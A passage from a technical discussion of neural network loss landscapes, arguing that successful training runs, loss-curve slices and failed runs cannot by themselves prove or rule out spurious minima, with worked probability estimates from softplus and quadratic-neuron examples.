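Some researchers infer the absence of spurious minima from successful training. In the softplus experiments described earlier, with 100 samples and 10 input dimensions, Soltanolkotabi and colleagues declared the landscape for a planted network free of spurious minima if all ten random starts reached a global minimum. In a curve fitted to the results, the probability of success reaches one half at 11.4 neurons, or 114 hidden weights. With random labels, gradient descent reached a perfect fit once md exceeded 1.5n, or 15 neurons.

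The threshold of 11.4 depends partly on the number of starts per network. If each run fails independently with a probability of about 6.7%, all ten runs succeed half the time. With 100 starts and the same failure rate, all the runs would succeed only 0.1% of the time, so the estimated threshold would be higher.

All 100 runs succeeded at each width from 13 neurons upwards. If the failure rate at a given width is the same for all ten planted networks, this result is compatible with a rate of up to 3% at 95% confidence. Even a much smaller rate would not rule out spurious minima. For example, ten quadratic neurons trained on one sample have infinitely many spurious minima, but the probability of finding one in 100 random starts is only 0.07%.

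Plots of the loss have a similar limitation. Sun and colleagues describe experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues in which the loss fell almost steadily along the straight line from the random start to the trained weights. That line passes through a tiny part of the weight space and ends at a point that training has already found. A dip in a one- or two-dimensional slice may be a saddle of the full loss, because the loss can fall in a direction that the slice leaves out.

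A failed run does not prove that a spurious minimum exists either, since the weights may be near a saddle, in a channel or still moving slowly, all of which are compatible with a small gradient. If the minimum is strict, a calculation like Safran and Shamir's, applied to the endpoint of a single run, can prove that it exists, but no finite number of successful runs can prove that there are no spurious minima.
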